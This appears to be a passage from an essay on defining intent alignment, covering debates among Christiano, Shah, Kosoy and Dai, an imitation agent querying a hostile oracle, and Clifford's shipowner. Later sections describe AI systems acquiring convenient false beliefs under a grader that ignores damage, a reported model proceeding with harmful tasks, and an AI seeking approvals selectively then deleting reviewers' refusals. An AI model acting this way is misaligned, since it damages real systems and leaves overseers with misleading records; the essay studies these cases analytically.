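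Shah said the kind of system Kosoy described is not intent aligned, though he acknowledged the case was fuzzy. He thought it was especially clear that the system isn't corrigible. Kosoy said intent alignment then seems to depend on how people interpret an algorithm, not just on the algorithm itself. Shah agreed, but thought an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe.

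An evaluator can usually tell a false belief from a fixed goal by correcting the belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes. That test doesn't work well here, because the system has heard the correction and discounted it. Enough further remarks would change its mind, so in principle it is only mistaken, but in practice it buys apples whatever its principal says. It seems sensible to call an AI mistaken about its principal's wishes only if a correction she could realistically give would change its behaviour.

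The evidence-relative standard does better. On any reasonable view of how people shop, her plain statement about what she likes is better evidence than her habit of buying whatever is by the door, so the system ought to buy oranges. In harder cases, nobody may know how a person's wishes relate to what she does and says, and then it is unclear what the evidence supports.

The fuzziness also matters to designers. Kosoy listed fourteen features of her own proposal for an AI that learns by questioning its user, such as handling inconsistent answers, changing preferences and questions the user can't answer. She asked which were necessary for intent alignment and which only for the stronger property she wanted, and said she couldn't tell. Shah replied that a few were ways of implementing something else, and that an intent-aligned AI should have most of the others, though not in every possible situation.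 That answer is fair, but it wouldn't help her decide which features to leave out.

### A careless helper and its oracle

Dai illustrates the same difficulty with a system made of two AIs. One is a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help the principal. Since it is no more capable than that person, its builders give it access to an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, which sets the oracle optimising for something hostile, and the world is destroyed. It is hard to say whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence.

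Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want the world destroyed and presumably didn't foresee it. Dai replied that once the oracle had turned hostile, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what the principal wanted. He added that researchers who worked out in advance which questions were safe to ask would surely be making progress on intent alignment, whereas Shah's answer implies they would only be making the imitation more competent.

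Shah then said that he had been thinking of the imitation alone. The combined system has no single motive, so he wouldn't apply the division to it, but if pressed he would say that the system fails on motivation. Dai pointed out that some of Christiano's own proposals also combine many agents. In one of them, a person can consult copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies.

Christiano was willing to describe systems of many agents as "trying" to do things. He said the oracle isn't aligned when it receives questions that turn it hostile, and the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. Dai inferred that alignment must then be a property of a system in a particular situation, and asked when an AI itself could be called aligned. For systems without one coherent aim, Christiano had suggested requiring that everything the system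 is trying to do is what the principal wants, though he said this wasn't great either. Shah ended up roughly agreeing with him. We can deny that the combined system is intent aligned even if we can't say what it is trying to do.

As with the 737 MAX, the verdict depends on what counts as part of the system. The imitation alone is aligned, because it would withdraw its question if it learned where the question would lead. The hostile oracle would carry on even if it learned that the principal objected. The belief-relative standard needs a single set of credences, but the oracle may be nearly certain of a disaster that the imitation thinks almost impossible. Averaging their credences would give a view that neither holds. The evidence-relative standard has the same problem, because the two may have quite different evidence. For most purposes the builders should be judged on the combination,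 since they decided to connect a careless questioner to a dangerous oracle.

### Convenient beliefs

In these cases the AI's mistakes don't come from anything it is inclined to do. W. K. Clifford described a different kind of mistake in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects it needs an expensive overhaul, but he reminds himself of the voyages it has survived and trusts in Providence until his doubts are gone. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths although he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

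By the belief-relative standard, the shipowner does nothing wrong when he lets the ship sail. A subjectivist can still condemn what he did earlier, when his own credences favoured an inspection and he chose to get rid of his doubts instead. On Christiano's definition, trying to do what the principal wants includes deciding sensibly when to ask her, so an AI that, like the shipowner, avoids questions because the answers might be unwelcome is probably trying to do something else.

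Neither reply works for an AI that never had the doubts. Suppose a developer trains many versions of an AI on 100 tasks and rewards only the ones they finish. In ten of the tasks, finishing would damage somebody's real computer system, but the grader doesn't check for that. A version that recognises the real systems leaves those ten tasks unfinished and scores 90. A version that mistakes them for simulations finishes every task and scores 100. The two may care equally about avoiding damage, but training will favour the one with the false belief. After enough training, the AI may sincerely believe that a real system is a simulation whenever finishing the task would damage it, without ever having reasoned dishonestly. Training on quizzes that penalise wrong answers makes a model's credences more accurate, but training with a grader that doesn't check for damage can make them less accurate.

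By Christiano's definition, an AI whose mistakes always favour finishing the task is aligned and merely incompetent. This is hard to accept, because such mistakes are as predictable as the effects of a bad motive and can do just as much harm.

An evaluator can sometimes detect a convenient belief by asking someone with no stake in the answer to look at the same evidence, as Anthropic did when it showed Mythos 5's results to separate copies of the model. Anthropic's replays also suggested that believing it was in a simulation often made no difference to whether Mythos 5 went ahead. If so, the belief is a poor excuse for what it did in those cases.

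An AI can also arrive at a convenient belief by consulting people selectively. Suppose an AI wants to publish some software and initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this is allowed. It can ask up to five reviewers, who judge independently. Each approves a permitted release 90 per cent of the time and a forbidden one 20 per cent of the time. If the AI keeps asking until someone approves, a forbidden release has a 67 per cent chance of getting an approval. If four reviewers refuse and the fifth approves, the AI might then condense its notes and keep only the approval.

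| What the AI takes into account | Odds that the release is allowed | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| The approval only | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| The approval and four refusals | 4.5 × (0.1/0.8)⁴, or about 1 to 910 | 0.1% |

If publishing is worthwhile whenever the credence is above one half, the AI ought to publish by the belief-relative standard. By the evidence-relative standard it ought not to, if the refusals still count as evidence available to it. That is doubtful if it has deleted them from its notes and no other record exists, so the evidence-relative standard may excuse it too.

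An AI could also avoid the refusals by not asking anyone, and then its evidence would leave the odds even. Kiesewetter's dynamic view handles this better than a simple evidence-relative standard, because it judges an agent by the evidence it would have had if it had investigated as it ought. To apply this view, an evaluator has to examine how the AI chose what to find out. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* suggests that this will matter more in future, because it expects powerful systems to build their picture of the world less by updating probabilities and more by planning how to improve it. Whenever such an AI decides not to pursue a question, an evaluator can ask whether its credences at the time justified that decision.
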